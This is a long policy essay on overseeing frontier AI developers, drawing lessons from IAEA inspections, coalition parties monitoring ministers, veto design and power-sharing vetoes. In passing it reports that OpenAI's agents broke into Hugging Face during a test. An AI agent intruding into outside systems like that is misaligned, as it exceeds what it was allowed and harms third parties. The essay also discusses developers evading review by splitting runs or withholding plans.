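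People usually picture independent oversight of AI as something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In 2023 Sam Altman and two other OpenAI founders proposed an "IAEA for superintelligence efforts", and UN Secretary-General António Guterres soon backed the idea, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

Governments founded the IAEA in 1957. Countries that join the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and must declare their nuclear material and let the agency check it. Inspectors compare a plant's records with what they find there, take samples, and install seals and cameras. If the records and findings don't match, the director general reports to the 35-country Board of Governors.

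The Board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) can find by majority vote that a country has broken its obligations, demand that it fix the breach and refer the case to the UN Security Council. The Council can impose sanctions or authorise force, unless one of its five permanent members vetoes the resolution. The agency never runs the plant. The inspected state keeps executive control and can continue enriching uranium throughout this process.

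Iran hid nuclear work from inspectors for years. In September 2005 the International Atomic Energy Agency's Board found it in non-compliance by 22 votes to 1, with 12 abstentions, and the following February the Board referred the case to the UN Security Council. The Council demanded in July 2006 that Iran suspend enrichment and imposed sanctions in December, but Iran kept enriching.

A 2015 agreement with six world powers changed Iran's conduct for a time. Iran gave up most of its enriched uranium and accepted closer inspection in return for relief from sanctions. The IAEA could confirm that Iran was keeping to the limits, but it could not keep the United States in the deal. The United States left in 2018, and Iran later enriched uranium to 60%, close to the level used in weapons. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board again found Iran in non-compliance. Israel attacked the next day, the United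 States bombed enrichment sites soon afterwards, and Iran then suspended its cooperation with the inspectors.

The agency influenced this case only by investigating and giving a credible verdict, which gave other governments years of warning and a set of facts to negotiate over. But whether Iran stopped depended on what those governments were willing to offer or threaten. Brundage concludes in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”* that such an agency may be necessary for AI but would not resolve the geopolitical conflicts around it.

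### Does the comparison hold?

Accascina argues for international testing of AI models from the point of view of countries with no AI laboratories. Nuclear inspectors work inside the facilities, which gives people in countries without nuclear programmes an assurance that no such country could have secured alone. Accascina asks why the other 191 states should not have the assurance that Britain and the United States get from testing models, and suggests that developers might welcome an international test because it would give them a credential to cite.

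There is also more agreement to build on than the diplomacy suggests. Brundage observes that people generally don't want AI to go rogue or make biological weapons easier to build. Some of the methods IAEA inspectors use may also work for AI. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) assesses 24 tools that the agency's safeguards department uses for their possible use on AI.

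One objection to modeling AI oversight on nuclear controls is that inspectors can count uranium, which is scarce and physical, whereas a stolen copy of a model fits on a few drives. An essay from *Foreign Affairs*, which Minval Politika published in Russian, adds that states built nuclear weapons and still control them tightly, while private companies build AI under commercial pressure and move faster than governments can regulate. It also warns against crediting nuclear controls with disputed successes. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* regards the whole analogy as flawed because AI is a general-purpose technology.

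These points are strong objections to inspecting all uses of AI, but much weaker objections to inspecting the largest training runs. Such a run needs many thousands of chips in buildings that draw as much power as a town, and only a few companies can afford one. An inspector could plausibly check whether the March run used the number of chips the developer declared. It would be much harder to tell from outside what the chips were computing, or whether the resulting model was dangerous.

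A more awkward difference is which countries get inspected. The IAEA's full safeguards apply to countries that have renounced nuclear weapons, while the five states that the treaty recognises as nuclear powers accept inspection only at facilities they choose to offer. An AI agency would have to inspect the leading powers themselves, because the dangerous projects are in the United States and China, and the countries asking for inspection mostly have none. Both countries could also veto any Security Council resolution against them, so referral to the Council, the last step in the nuclear procedure, would be useless against them.

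Regroup Playbook prefers aviation to nuclear technology as a model, because AI is already part of daily life, while nuclear technology was secret from the start. Countries agree on common safety standards for aircraft through a UN agency, national regulators enforce them, and a government that distrusts another country's oversight can keep that country's airlines out. Gordon LaForge and Robert C. Orr propose something similar for AI, according to PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026). Under their proposal, countries such as India, Japan, Brazil and the EU's members would together admit only models that had passed safety tests and independent audits.

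This would give the middle powers a veto over access to their own markets, which they do control. It could also affect models sold elsewhere, because training a frontier model costs so much that companies would rather meet the strictest standard than build a separate version for each country. Speakers at a conference in New York made that argument in September, according to El Cronista's *UN: AI experts demand independent inspections and emergency shutdown mechanisms*. But closing a market hurts a company only when it wants to sell there. A developer could still train a model, use it internally to build the next one, and apply for permission to sell later.

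In two articles for the law and policy site Just Security, the legal scholars Craig Martin and Michael J. Kelly start with the United States and China, the two governments that could stop a frontier training run. *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that mutual restraint on frontier development is the rational choice for each state. *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) holds that governments can constrain development and deployment in ways that allow verification, reporting and independent audit.

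In a one-off prisoner's dilemma, restraint is not rational for either side. It becomes rational if each government fears an uncontrolled race more than it values a short lead, or if the two expect to deal with each other repeatedly and can catch cheating in time to respond. Catching cheating requires verification. The dialogue that Trump and Xi agreed on includes no verification, so at present neither government would have much reason to believe the other's promise to wait.

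A verified agreement between the United States and China would not need the Security Council to enforce it, since either country could answer a violation by resuming its own training runs. That penalty is crude and dangerous, but both could impose it. Norway and Canada would also benefit from the agreement, but they have no comparable runs to resume, and they would know only what the American and Chinese governments chose to tell them about violations.

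## How do coalition parties check ministries they do not run?

Norway and Canada would have few ways to check what Washington and Beijing told them. A small party in a coalition government has more. In most democracies, two or more parties govern together and divide the ministries among themselves. Each party is a minority partner in the ministries it does not run, and depends on other parties' ministers to carry out what they all agreed. Parliaments keep records of bills, amendments and questions, so political scientists have better data on these partners than on any other case of influence without executive control.

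### How a minister drifts from the deal

Suppose a coalition agrees on a moderate increase in unemployment benefits. The cabinet has too little time and technical knowledge to write the law itself, so it delegates the job to the responsible minister, whose civil servants know what each benefit rule costs and whom it affects. Coalition partners who run other ministries have no staff with this expertise.

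The minister also has a reason to exploit his advantage, because the parties govern together but run for election separately. One way to do so is drift through drafting. If his own voters dislike benefits, he can draft a smaller increase than the coalition agreed and present it as the most that the budget allows. His partners will struggle to disprove his figures. Another is gatekeeping, in which he drafts nothing, saying that the subject is complicated or that other bills are more urgent, and the increase never reaches the cabinet. *Ministerial Autonomy, Parliamentary Scrutiny and Government Reform Output in Parliamentary Democracies* (Bäck, Müller and colleagues, 2021) treats drafting and gatekeeping as separate powers and finds that oversight works much better against drafting.

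Michael Laver and Kenneth Shepsle argued in the 1990s that each party in effect dictates policy in the ministries it controls. *Keeping tabs through collaboration* points out that, if they are right, a party cannot enforce the coalition agreement outside its own ministries, so the agreement is essentially void there.

### Two parties and two policies

In a simple example, two parties must settle two policies, each on a scale from 0 to 10. Party A wants 0 on both (0,0), and party B wants 10 on both (10,10). A runs the ministry responsible for the first policy, and B runs the ministry responsible for the second. Each party cares equally about both policies and prefers results closer to its ideal, measured in a straight line on a graph of the two scales.

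If each ministry follows its own party's preference, the result is (0,10), which is 10 away from each party's ideal. Both parties would prefer a compromise at (5,5), which is about 7.1 from each ideal (the square root of 5² + 5²). Bäck and colleagues use similar diagrams to show why such a compromise is hard to keep.

| Who keeps the deal | Result | Distance from A's ideal | Distance from B's ideal |
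|---|---|---|---|
| Both | (5,5) | 7.1 | 7.1 |
| Neither | (0,10) | 10 | 10 |
| Only B | (0,5) | 5 | 11.2 |
| Only A | (5,10) | 11.2 | 5 |

If B keeps the deal and A breaks it, A ends up 5 from its ideal and B ends up about 11.2 from its own, which is worse for B than having no deal. A also gains by breaking the deal if it expects B to break it, since A would end up 10 from its ideal instead of about 11.2. B faces the same choice with the roles reversed. Without some check, both will probably break the deal and end up at (0,10), although both prefer (5,5). Rival developers face the same prisoner's dilemma over delaying a training run.

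Monitoring solves this problem if each party can see what the other's ministry is doing in time to correct it. The party under inspection benefits too. Party A ends up 7.1 from its ideal if B trusts it and 10 away if B does not, so A has a reason to let B look at its files.

But checking takes effort, and a partner will tolerate some drift to avoid it. Martin and Vanberg (2005), in *Coalition Policymaking and Legislative Review*, model this for a single policy. For the first policy in the example, the deal is 5 and B wants 10. If B finds the effort of challenging a bill as bad as losing two points of policy, A can propose 3 and B will let it pass. If B finds it as bad as losing five points or more, A can propose 0. A partner with few staff will therefore tolerate more drift, even if it has the legal right to object.

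The model also explains why a minister may propose a bill that he knows his partners will rewrite. When the parties disagree strongly, he may gain more from showing his voters that he tried than from offering a draft his partners would accept. Heavy amendments therefore don't always mean that a minister tried to cheat and failed.

### What committees correct

In many parliaments, a committee examines each bill before the final vote. It can often call witnesses, demand documents and propose changes, and its members learn the subject over the years. Martin and Vanberg (2004), in *Policing the Bargain*, found that coalition parties in Germany and the Netherlands use this scrutiny on bills from one another's ministers.

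In their 2005 study, Martin and Vanberg compared the first and last versions of 336 government bills that the two countries' parliaments considered between 1982 and 1994, and counted the articles that parliament altered, deleted or added. Parliament left about 30% of the bills unchanged. The average bill had about eight articles, and parliament made about four changes to it.

Parliament changed bills more when the coalition parties disagreed about the subject. When their disagreement was one standard deviation greater (roughly the typical difference between one bill and the average), parliament made about 30% more changes. Disagreement between the minister and the opposition had no detectable effect, although it was almost four times as large on average. The changes therefore seem to depend on whether the government needs the objectors' votes. If committees were simply repairing controversial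 drafts, they should also have made more changes to the bills that the opposition disliked most.

Counting changed articles is a crude measure, because one altered number can matter more than ten redrafted clauses. Martin and Vanberg's book *Parliaments and Coalitions* extended the work to roughly 1,300 bills in five democracies, but a larger sample does not fix that problem. Their later paper, *Coalition Government, Legislative Institutions, and Public Policy in Parliamentary Democracies* (2020), examined policy itself by analysing changes in social protection in 15 countries. Policy reflected a compromise among the governing parties where parliamentary rules let partners enforce a bargain, and the wishes of the party that ran the ministry where the rules did not.

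According to Martin and Vanberg's working paper *Government Responsiveness, Legislative Institutions, and Unemployment Policy in Parliamentary Democracies*, a strong parliament has many small committees that match the ministries. These committees can compel witnesses and documents and rewrite bills themselves, and parliament does not restrict them with a binding debate beforehand. Ministers cannot rush a bill through or force a take-it-or-leave-it vote. On an index of these eight features, the Netherlands scored highest at 0.88, followed by Austria and Germany. France scored −1.18, Ireland −1.84 and Britain −2.51.

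The working paper tests the index on unemployment benefits over 498 country-years (one country for one year). In parliaments like Germany's, benefits moved with the position of the coalition as a whole. In parliaments like France's, they moved with the position of the minister's party, but tended to stay as they were when the rest of the coalition had moved far enough away from the minister. The coalition partners could apparently stop the minister from changing the law but not make him pass the one they wanted.

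A governing party can also check a partner's minister by chairing the committee that oversees the ministry. For example, the chair of the health committee may come from a different governing party than the health minister. *Shadowing Ministers* (Carroll and Cox, 2012) found that in 19 mostly European democracies, this kind of shadowing was more likely the more a minister's party disagreed with its partners. Parties evidently use chairs to watch the ministers they expect trouble from, but appointments alone don't show whether those ministers then behave better.

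### A watchdog inside the ministry

By the time a committee sees a bill, the minister has already announced it. To step in earlier, a coalition partner can place one of its own politicians in the ministry as a junior minister, a political post just below the minister's. The junior minister can see drafts and learn which alternatives the department has considered. Michael Thies argued in 2001 that coalition parties use these posts to keep watch on one another, and Martin and Vanberg regard the pattern of appointments as clear support for his argument.

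Martin and Vanberg's data on German and Dutch bills support the same conclusion. Parliament made about 27% fewer changes to bills from ministries where a coalition partner had a junior minister, probably because the junior minister had already caught departures from the coalition's agreed policy. But the study could not observe what the junior ministers did. Parliament would also have made fewer changes if junior ministers had come to share their department's view and told their parties that the bills were fine.

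*Reassessing the Role and the Benefits of Junior Ministers in Coalition Governments* draws on interviews, personal calendars and coalition agreements from Israel. Junior ministers from rival parties had the ability and the motive to monitor the minister, but did so only in limited circumstances. They also worked on policy themselves, including issues their own party cared about. Counting junior posts therefore probably overstates how much monitoring happens.

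Small parties are also entitled to only a few junior minister posts, so they can't cover every ministry, and they tend to fill posts in the ministries where they disagree most with their partners. A junior minister who finds a problem may still lack the staff to write an alternative or the authority to make the minister accept it.

### What a minister never proposes

Bäck and colleagues found that even strong parliaments have trouble making a minister act. They used more than 1,200 country reports from the OECD and the Economist Intelligence Unit, a research business, to compile over 2,000 important social and economic reforms by coalition governments in nine countries between 1985 and 2005. The countries were Austria, Belgium, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy and the Netherlands. Each reform was one specific change, such as a higher retirement age or looser limits on shop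 opening hours, so a single law could contain several.

The study assumes that a minister who inherits policies from a very different party will want to change a lot. If ministers control policy, the number of reforms should increase with the distance between the new minister's party and the old one's, judging by their election manifestos. If the coalition as a whole controls policy, the number should depend on how far the new coalition's average position is from the previous one's.

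Strong parliamentary review seems to stop ministers from simply carrying out their own party's programme. Where parliament was as weak as Ireland's in the 1980s, a one-unit change in the position of the minister's party led to about nine more reforms in that policy area during a government's time in office, an increase of about 70% on the average of 12.7. In parliaments as strong as those of Austria, Germany and the Netherlands, the effect almost disappeared.

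Bäck and colleagues found that the coalition's shared wishes counted for less where parliamentary committees were strong. A one-unit move in the coalition's position was associated with about seven more reforms in the weakest parliaments, but with fewer reforms in the strongest. They had predicted the opposite, because partners on a committee that can rewrite a bill can also add measures that the minister left out.

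A minister who expects his coalition partners to rewrite his bill in committee, while his voters watch him lose, may prefer to shelve it. The partners can write their own bill, but they lack the department's experts and contacts, so in practice they may only be able to amend bills that ministers have introduced. Where parliament has little power to change bills, a minister may be more willing to take up a partner's issue because he can shape the result to suit his own party. Strong review can therefore bring bills closer to the coalition agreement, but it can also discourage ministers from introducing them.

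The two-policy example shows how this can harm a partner. Suppose the law on the first policy stands at 1 when the coalition takes office, and the deal is to move it to 5. If A proposes 0, B's committee members can amend the bill to 5, but if A proposes nothing, they have no bill to amend and the law stays at 1. B keeps its side of the deal, so the result is (1,5), about 5.1 from A's ideal and 10.3 from B's. A gains nearly as much as it could have by cheating openly, and B is slightly worse off than it would be with no deal.

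The evidence for gatekeeping is indirect, though, because a shelved bill does not appear in a list of reforms and the researchers have to infer it from the reforms that are missing. Some of those reforms may have been dropped because the partners objected in cabinet, which would mean oversight was working as intended. Among the nine countries, only Ireland and France had clearly weak parliaments, so the comparison between strong and weak parliaments depends heavily on two cases. But Martin and Vanberg's working paper used different data and also found that partners could block a minister more easily than make him act. Oversight is probably better at correcting proposals than at producing them, though how much better is uncertain.

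### The Liberal Democrats, 2010 to 2015

The Liberal Democrats joined the Conservatives in 2010 in Britain's first formal coalition since the Second World War. They had 57 MPs to the Conservatives' 306. Their leader, Nick Clegg, became deputy prime minister, and they ran the departments for business, Scotland, and energy and climate change. Conservatives ran the others, including the Treasury, the Home Office, health, education and welfare. Britain had the weakest parliament of the 15 on Martin and Vanberg's index, so the Liberal Democrats could not expect much help from committees in checking Conservative ministers.

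The Liberal Democrats were also short of staff. When they entered government, they lost the public money that helps British opposition parties pay for research. They spread their junior ministers widely, and Martin and Whitaker (2019) report in *Beyond Committees* that the party had someone in every department except Northern Ireland at some point in the five years. But one politician with other duties cannot follow everything a large department does.

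The Liberal Democrats sometimes had poor information from the start. Conservative ministers reformed the National Health Service in ways their election manifesto had not described in detail, so the Liberal Democrats could not have studied those details there before agreeing to the coalition.

MPs outside the government could find out more by sending a written question to any department, which normally had to answer within about a week. The government's code says that ministers who knowingly mislead parliament should offer to resign. In October 2013 the Liberal Democrat MP Sarah Teather asked Iain Duncan Smith, the Conservative welfare secretary, about changes to the penalties for unemployed people who broke benefit rules. She wanted to know how he had assessed the effect on the health of claimants and their dependants. The changes were already a year old, so a committee that examined only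 new bills would have had no reason to ask about them.

Martin and Whitaker collected all 190,549 written questions from the 2010–15 parliament and found that MPs from the governing parties asked more where the two parties disagreed. According to their model, an otherwise typical MP would ask a department run by his own party 7.3 questions over the five years. He would ask 14.2 of a department run by the other party if the two parties disagreed as much as they did on defence, where the gap was widest.

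The Liberal Democrats' share of this work depended on a few people. Their MPs asked 10,221 questions, about 18% of which came from Bob Russell and Adrian Sanders. Many of their colleagues held government posts at some point, and ministers do not ask questions. Labour, the main opposition party, asked more than ten times as many questions as the Liberal Democrats.

The effect of the questions is less clear. Martin and Whitaker suspect that ministers behave better when they know MPs can ask, which is plausible, but the study counted questions and did not measure what ministers did after answering them. An MP also has to suspect something before she can ask about it, so a party with few researchers and one junior minister in a department will miss a good deal of drift.

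### A developer in the minister's place

A developer that shares oversight with partners has the same advantages as a minister. Its staff know the subject best, write the plans, and decide when to submit them. When the developer submits its plan for a training run, partners with their own experts and a right to see documents have a fair chance of getting it changed, as a strong parliamentary committee would with a bill.

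Partners will have much less influence over what the developer never submits. If they can review only runs above a certain size, the developer can split a large run in two. If they can review only releases, they won't see tests like the one that led to the Hugging Face attack. If developers respond as ministers do in strong parliaments, stricter review will give them more reason to withhold plans.

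A developer's control over what gets proposed matters most when its partners want something new. If a training run cannot begin without their consent, the developer has to submit a proposal to get its run. But if the partners want better monitoring of agents inside the company, the developer can submit nothing and leave the old monitoring in place. To change that, the partners need more than a veto. They need the right to put their own proposal on the agenda and enough technical staff to write it. Coalition parties seldom have such staff outside the ministries they run.

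Written questions would be easy to add. Partners could have the right to ask about anything, including matters the developer had not submitted. The developer would have to answer by a deadline and would face a penalty for a misleading answer. The European Commission already has a similar power over the developers of general-purpose models. Developers could also let partners place their own people inside the company, much like junior ministers. The Israeli study suggests that monitoring should be their main job, because otherwise they may spend their time on other work.

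Several states running a project together would face this problem too. *Keeping tabs on your cooperating partners* argues that states sharing an international bureaucracy watch one another for much the same reasons as coalition parties do. It uses the European Commission to show that the idea is plausible, but this evidence is weaker than that from the studies of parliaments.

Elections and a shared parliamentary majority give coalition parties two advantages that a developer's partners usually lack. A minister whose partners accuse him of breaking the deal has to defend himself to voters within a few years, while the public cannot vote out a developer's chief executive. A minister also needs his partners' votes to pass a bill, and the whole government may fall if they withdraw their support. A developer needs nobody's votes to start a training run unless a law or contract requires them.

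Coalition parties also inspect one another. Each runs some ministries and watches others, so strong parliamentary committees protect a party as well as constrain it. The political scientist Radoslaw Zubek finds that parliaments tend to strengthen committees' powers to challenge ministers when the coalition parties disagree substantially and are about equally likely to be the one making proposals. In most arrangements for frontier AI, one company makes all the proposals and its partners review them. That company has much less to gain from strong review, so its partners should probably insist on strong review powers before they commit money or chips.

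## What do veto rights and guaranteed seats protect, and what do they cost?

A coalition party can threaten to bring down the government if a partner's minister breaks the coalition agreement. A group that is always in the minority can't make this threat, because the majority can govern without it. Some divided countries therefore guarantee such groups seats in government and vetoes, whether or not the majority needs their votes. States or developers that expected to lose most votes in an AI body would probably want similar guarantees.

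### Lijphart's four devices

For much of the 20th century, Dutch Calvinists, Catholics, socialists and liberals largely lived apart, with their own schools, hospitals and newspapers, but their leaders governed together and the country stayed stable. The political scientist Arend Lijphart called this "consociational democracy". In *Democracy in Plural Societies* (1977), he described four devices behind it, which he also found in Belgium, Austria and Switzerland.

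Joint government, which Lijphart called a grand coalition, brings the leaders of all the main groups into office together. The equivalent in an AI body would be a board with a seat for every member state or developer. A seat lets a member read the papers and argue about the March run, but on a board of nine with one vote each, the other eight can still outvote it.

A mutual veto lets each group block decisions on matters vital to it. For example, a state could veto military use of a shared model, and a developer could veto any order to hand the weights to someone else. Lijphart expected groups to use their vetoes sparingly, because a group that blocks its rivals can expect them to block it later.

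Proportional posts give a group with 30% of the population about 30% of the jobs in the police and civil service. Members of an AI body could divide engineering and inspection jobs in the same way, by size or contribution. These jobs may matter more than they seem, because an engineer can see a training plan months before the board does.

Group self-rule lets each group manage its own affairs, such as its schools. Each state could decide how people may use a shared model on its territory, and each developer could train smaller models as it liked. Self-rule suits decisions whose effects stay within the group, but it suits frontier training badly because the effects can reach outsiders, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

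Lijphart thought that the leaders' deliberate effort to cooperate mattered more than any particular institution. Some critics doubt that the institutions made the Netherlands stable, because the country had few riots even before it adopted them. The same doubt applies to most evidence on power-sharing, since people who already get along find it easier to share power.

### How each veto leaves less room for change

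In *Veto Players* (2002), the political scientist George Tsebelis defined a veto player as someone who must agree before the existing policy can change. Adding veto players with different aims leaves fewer changes that all of them will accept.

Suppose an AI body requires developers to test each model for four weeks before release. Each member has an ideal number of weeks, and accepts a different number only if it is at least as close to that ideal as four is. Member A wants 12 weeks, which is eight more than the current rule, so it accepts anything from 4 to 20 weeks. The table adds three more members with vetoes, one at a time.

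| Member added | Its ideal | What it accepts | What all veto holders so far accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 weeks | 4 to 20 | 4 to 20 |
| B | 8 weeks | 4 to 12 | 4 to 12 |
| C | 5 weeks | 4 to 6 | 4 to 6 |
| D | 3 weeks | 2 to 4 | Only 4 |

Once D has a veto, the rule stays at four weeks, although three of the four members want more testing. The problem comes from what D wants, not from the number of vetoes. If a member that wants 10 weeks joined A and B, it would accept anything from 4 to 16 weeks, which includes everything A and B could agree on, so its veto would change nothing. Ten like-minded governments could all hold vetoes with little effect on what they could agree on, but a single government that wants very little testing could use its veto to prevent every improvement.

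The starting point also matters. If the charter had begun with 20 weeks of testing, all four members would accept any rule between 4 and 20. They are stuck only when the existing rule lies between the lowest and highest ideals, here 3 and 12. The first rule in a charter can therefore last a long time, whether good or bad. That is a particular problem for AI, because a rule that suits the models of 2026 may not suit those of 2028.

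The example leaves out bargaining across issues. D might accept eight weeks of testing in return for more computing power. Such trades can make real bodies with many vetoes more flexible than the theory suggests. Anthony McGann and Michael Latner argued in 2013 that this is true of consensus democracies.

### The default rule decides whom a veto helps

The default for a training run is whatever happens if the members decide nothing. Suppose a run is planned for the first of March, and each of the board's five members has a veto and a 30% chance of judging the run too dangerous, independently of the others.

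If the run needs the board's consent, it starts only when all five members approve, which happens about 17% of the time (0.7⁵). If instead the developer may start unless the board orders it to stop, and any member can veto that order, the board stops the run only when all five find it too dangerous, which happens about 0.2% of the time. With a simple majority and no vetoes, the run would start about 84% of the time under either default.

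The members and their opinions are the same in each case. In practice they would look at the same evidence and often agree, so the gap between 17% and 99.8% would be smaller, but the direction would not change. Each added veto makes training easier to block if training needs consent, but harder to block if it may proceed unless the board stops it, because any member with a veto can then block a stop order. A developer negotiating a charter could therefore seem generous by offering each partner a veto over stop orders, while losing nothing.

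Requiring consent isn't always safer, though. If new monitoring rules need every member's approval, one member can keep the old rules in place. A careful charter would require consent to start or enlarge a training run, but let a much smaller number of members order a pause or a safety measure.

Permission could also expire. If the developer has to renew it every three months, a partner's veto remains useful after the run has begun. But each renewal also lets a member demand an unrelated favour when the developer has spent most of the money.

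*Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) proposes braking vetoes for AI research with military uses. Universities, funders and affected communities could block the transfer or deployment of research, but not the research itself. Thresholds fixed in advance would trigger the veto, which could be appealed, and those who used it would be protected. These limits are sensible, but the evidence for the proposal is thin. In the paper's toy model, six people in a chain share responsibility, and only about 13% of it is enforceable under the standard settings. Adding a veto raises the figure to 100%, but only because the model assumes this. The paper also treats nuclear inspection as a kind of veto, although inspectors could not stop Iran from enriching uranium.

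### Consent by silence at the European Central Bank

Requiring prior consent causes delays, because nothing can happen until busy people have replied. The European Central Bank (ECB) avoids this when it supervises the euro area's large banks. Its Supervisory Board, which consists mainly of national bank supervisors, drafts a complete decision, such as a penalty or the withdrawal of a licence. The board then sends the draft to the ECB's highest body, the Governing Council, which includes the heads of the national central banks.

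The Supervisory Board's draft takes effect unless the Governing Council objects. The governing EU regulation, published on EUR-Lex, gives the Council at most ten working days to do so, or 48 hours in an emergency. The Council must give its reasons in writing, especially any concerns about monetary policy. According to Banco de España's *How decisions are taken*, the Council can send the draft back but cannot rewrite it. The Supervisory Board then submits a new one. If national supervisors disagree about the objection, a mediation panel with one member from each participating country can settle the matter by simple majority.

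| | Prior consent | Non-objection |
|---|---|---|
| What happens if nobody answers | The proposal fails | The proposal takes effect |
| Who has to act in time | The person who wants the decision | The person who opposes it |
| Who suffers from a shortage of staff | Mostly the proposer, who has to wait | Mostly the objector, who may miss the deadline |

At the ECB, supervisors write the draft, so silence helps them act against a bank. A developer might like to use this procedure for its own training plans, because an understaffed partner could easily miss the deadline, but silence would then help the developer instead of its overseers. The AI equivalent of the ECB's system would be an order to pause a run, drafted by inspectors, that took effect unless the partners' board objected within 48 hours. The charter could still require explicit consent before a large run began.

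Banks also have protections under this system. According to the ECB's *Decision-making*, they can see the file and comment on a draft decision that would harm them before it takes effect. Once it does, a bank can ask a separate review board for an opinion, but the request does not suspend the decision. If AI oversight worked the same way, a training run could finish before an appeal did.

### Three national vetoes

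Northern Ireland, Belgium and Bosnia and Herzegovina all protect their main communities with a veto or something close to one. They differ in how easily a group can use it and in what happens once it does.

| | Northern Ireland's petition of concern | Belgium's alarm bell | Bosnia's vital-interest veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | 30 of the 90 Assembly members, who cannot all belong to one party | Three-quarters of a language group in either house of the federal parliament | A majority of the Bosniak, Croat or Serb delegates in the upper house, where each group has five |
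| Scope | Most votes, but not the first vote on a bill's principles or penalties for members' conduct | Bills that could seriously harm relations between the communities, except budgets and laws that already need a special majority | Any proposed decision that the delegates declare harmful to a vital interest, which the constitution does not define |
| Time limit | 14 days, after which 30 members must confirm the petition | 30 days for the cabinet to give an opinion; each group can use it once per bill | Five days for a joint commission if another group objects; then the Constitutional Court |
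| Override | A majority of both nationalists and unionists, or 60% of all those voting with at least 40% of each | An ordinary vote after the cabinet's opinion | A majority of each group's delegates, unless the court rejects the objection |
| Record | 115 petitions in 2011–16; at least three in 2026 | Very rare; the known cases are from 1985 and 2010 | Rare in the state parliament |

Belgium's procedure only delays a bill. It sends the dispute to the cabinet, which must have equal numbers of Dutch-speaking and French-speaking ministers, apart from the prime minister, so the minority can bargain there on equal terms. This works only while the cabinet is functioning. In 2010 French-speaking members used the procedure against a bill to split an electoral district around Brussels, but the government had already collapsed over the same dispute.

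In Bosnia, a group can claim that almost anything is a vital interest, but the Constitutional Court can reject the claim, as it did in 2005 when Croat delegates objected to a broadcasting bill. An AI oversight body could similarly have an independent panel, perhaps of judges and engineers, decide whether a member's objection really concerned safety.

Bosnian politicians also have an easier way to block a bill. The country consists of two largely self-governing territories, and members of parliament from either one can defeat a bill if enough of them vote against it, without claiming any vital interest. They have blocked far more bills this way than by claiming a vital interest. Limiting one veto does little good if its holders have another with fewer conditions.

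Northern Ireland has the richest record. The original *Northern Ireland Act 1998* let any 30 members demand a cross-community vote by signing a petition of concern. Members submitted only seven petitions between 1998 and 2003, but 33 in the assembly of 2007–11 and 115 in the next one. The Detail's *Stormont's petition of concern used 115 times in five years* found that those 115 petitions concerned 31 separate bills and motions, because members often blocked many amendments to the same bill. Democratic Unionist Party members signed 86 of the 115 petitions. Members used petitions three times when politicians faced reprimands, which is hard to describe as protecting a community.

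Some of this was symbolic. *Petitions of Concern* notes that many petitions concerned motions with no immediate legislative effect, and that members had used the procedure on bills only 24 times by March 2013. The parties still agreed in 2020 to use it only in exceptional circumstances. The UK government's *First Report on the Use of the Petition of Concern Mechanism* says they did so because of concern that members were departing from the procedure's purpose as a cross-community safeguard.

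A 2022 amendment to the *Northern Ireland Act 1998* added the waiting period, the second confirmation and the rule against single-party petitions. Petitions had already become harder in 2017, when the assembly shrank from 108 members to 90 but the threshold stayed at 30, a third of the new total. The DUP had 38 seats when it blocked same-sex marriage in November 2015, but it has since needed help from other parties. agendaNi's *Unionists veto EU observer status motion* reports that no petition succeeded again until January 2026.

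That petition defeated a non-binding motion in favour of observer status for Northern Ireland in the European Parliament. Under the 2020 deal, petitions were not supposed to apply to motions without legal effect, but the assembly had not yet written the necessary rules. In June the DUP used a petition to halt a proposal to raise the age of criminal responsibility from 10 to 14. Four members of the smaller Ulster Unionist Party supplied the missing signatures, according to Head Topics' *Unionist Veto Blocks Plan to Raise Minimum Age of Criminal Responsibility*. Their leader thought the proposal needed a complete rewrite. His party could have stopped the petition by withholding those signatures.

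The November petition, which defeated a bill requiring a plan for staffing Irish-language schools, was more worrying. Republican News' *Unionist veto recalls the Orange state* (2026), which is openly hostile to the unionist parties, presents the petition as retaliation. After politicians from Sinn Féin, the main nationalist party, joined a protest against a Protestant parade, the DUP's leader had said he would use the mechanisms available to him to frustrate Sinn Féin. The DUP education minister said he was already doing the work the bill required, according to 24-ore's *Projektligji për shkollat në gjuhën irlandeze pritet të bjerë në Stormont*. If retaliation was part of the motive, neither the second party nor the two-week wait prevented it. A government angry about tariffs could similarly use a veto in an AI body to retaliate.

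Veto holders can also resist changes to the veto. In November 2026 a Northern Ireland Assembly committee proposed new rules for petitions of concern, including one to stop members from imposing several 14-day waits in a row. The assembly must approve the rules with cross-community support, according to its *Assembly Committee on Procedures Brings Forward New Procedures on Petitions of Concern*. An earlier committee considered replacing the petitions with a 65% majority, but the assembly's *Review of Petitions of Concern* records that the parties could not agree.

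### When a guaranteed seat becomes a veto

Northern Ireland's first minister and deputy first minister hold a joint office. One comes from each of the two main communities, and neither can stay in office if the other leaves. The DUP's first minister resigned in February 2022 in protest at post-Brexit trading arrangements, and there was no functioning executive for about two years. The Irish Times' *Ireland and Britain must work on ‘Plan B’* (2024) describes a meeting in January 2024 at which the DUP would not support the election of a speaker, so the assembly could not do any other business. The British government was offering £3.3 billion if the executive returned.

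In the autumn of 2026 the DUP took a smaller step. Its deputy first minister, Emma Little-Pengelly, would no longer give First Minister Michelle O'Neill the permission she needed to attend official engagements alone. The Journal's *O’Neill hits out at 'undemocratic' DUP block of engagements* notes that Little-Pengelly's resignation would have forced O'Neill out automatically. Leaving such a post vacant can stop the whole government, a stronger power than using the petition of concern to block a bill.

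An AI body could create the same power by accident if its charter required every major member to be present for the board to meet. A member that disliked one decision could then block every decision by staying away. Northern Ireland at least had civil servants and the British government to fall back on. If an AI board cannot meet, the default rule determines whether the developer stops or carries on without supervision.

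To stop a member from blocking decisions by refusing to attend, the charter could let the others proceed after a fixed period. A guaranteed seat would then give members less protection against decisions made in their absence, but a member who attended would still have its vote and any specific vetoes.

### What power-sharing did for democracies

One country's experience can't show whether power-sharing generally works, because each country has its own history. Graham and colleagues therefore studied every democracy from 1975 to 2015, a period in which 37 of them broke down. They combined data on 19 institutions into scores for inclusive, dispersive and constraining power-sharing.

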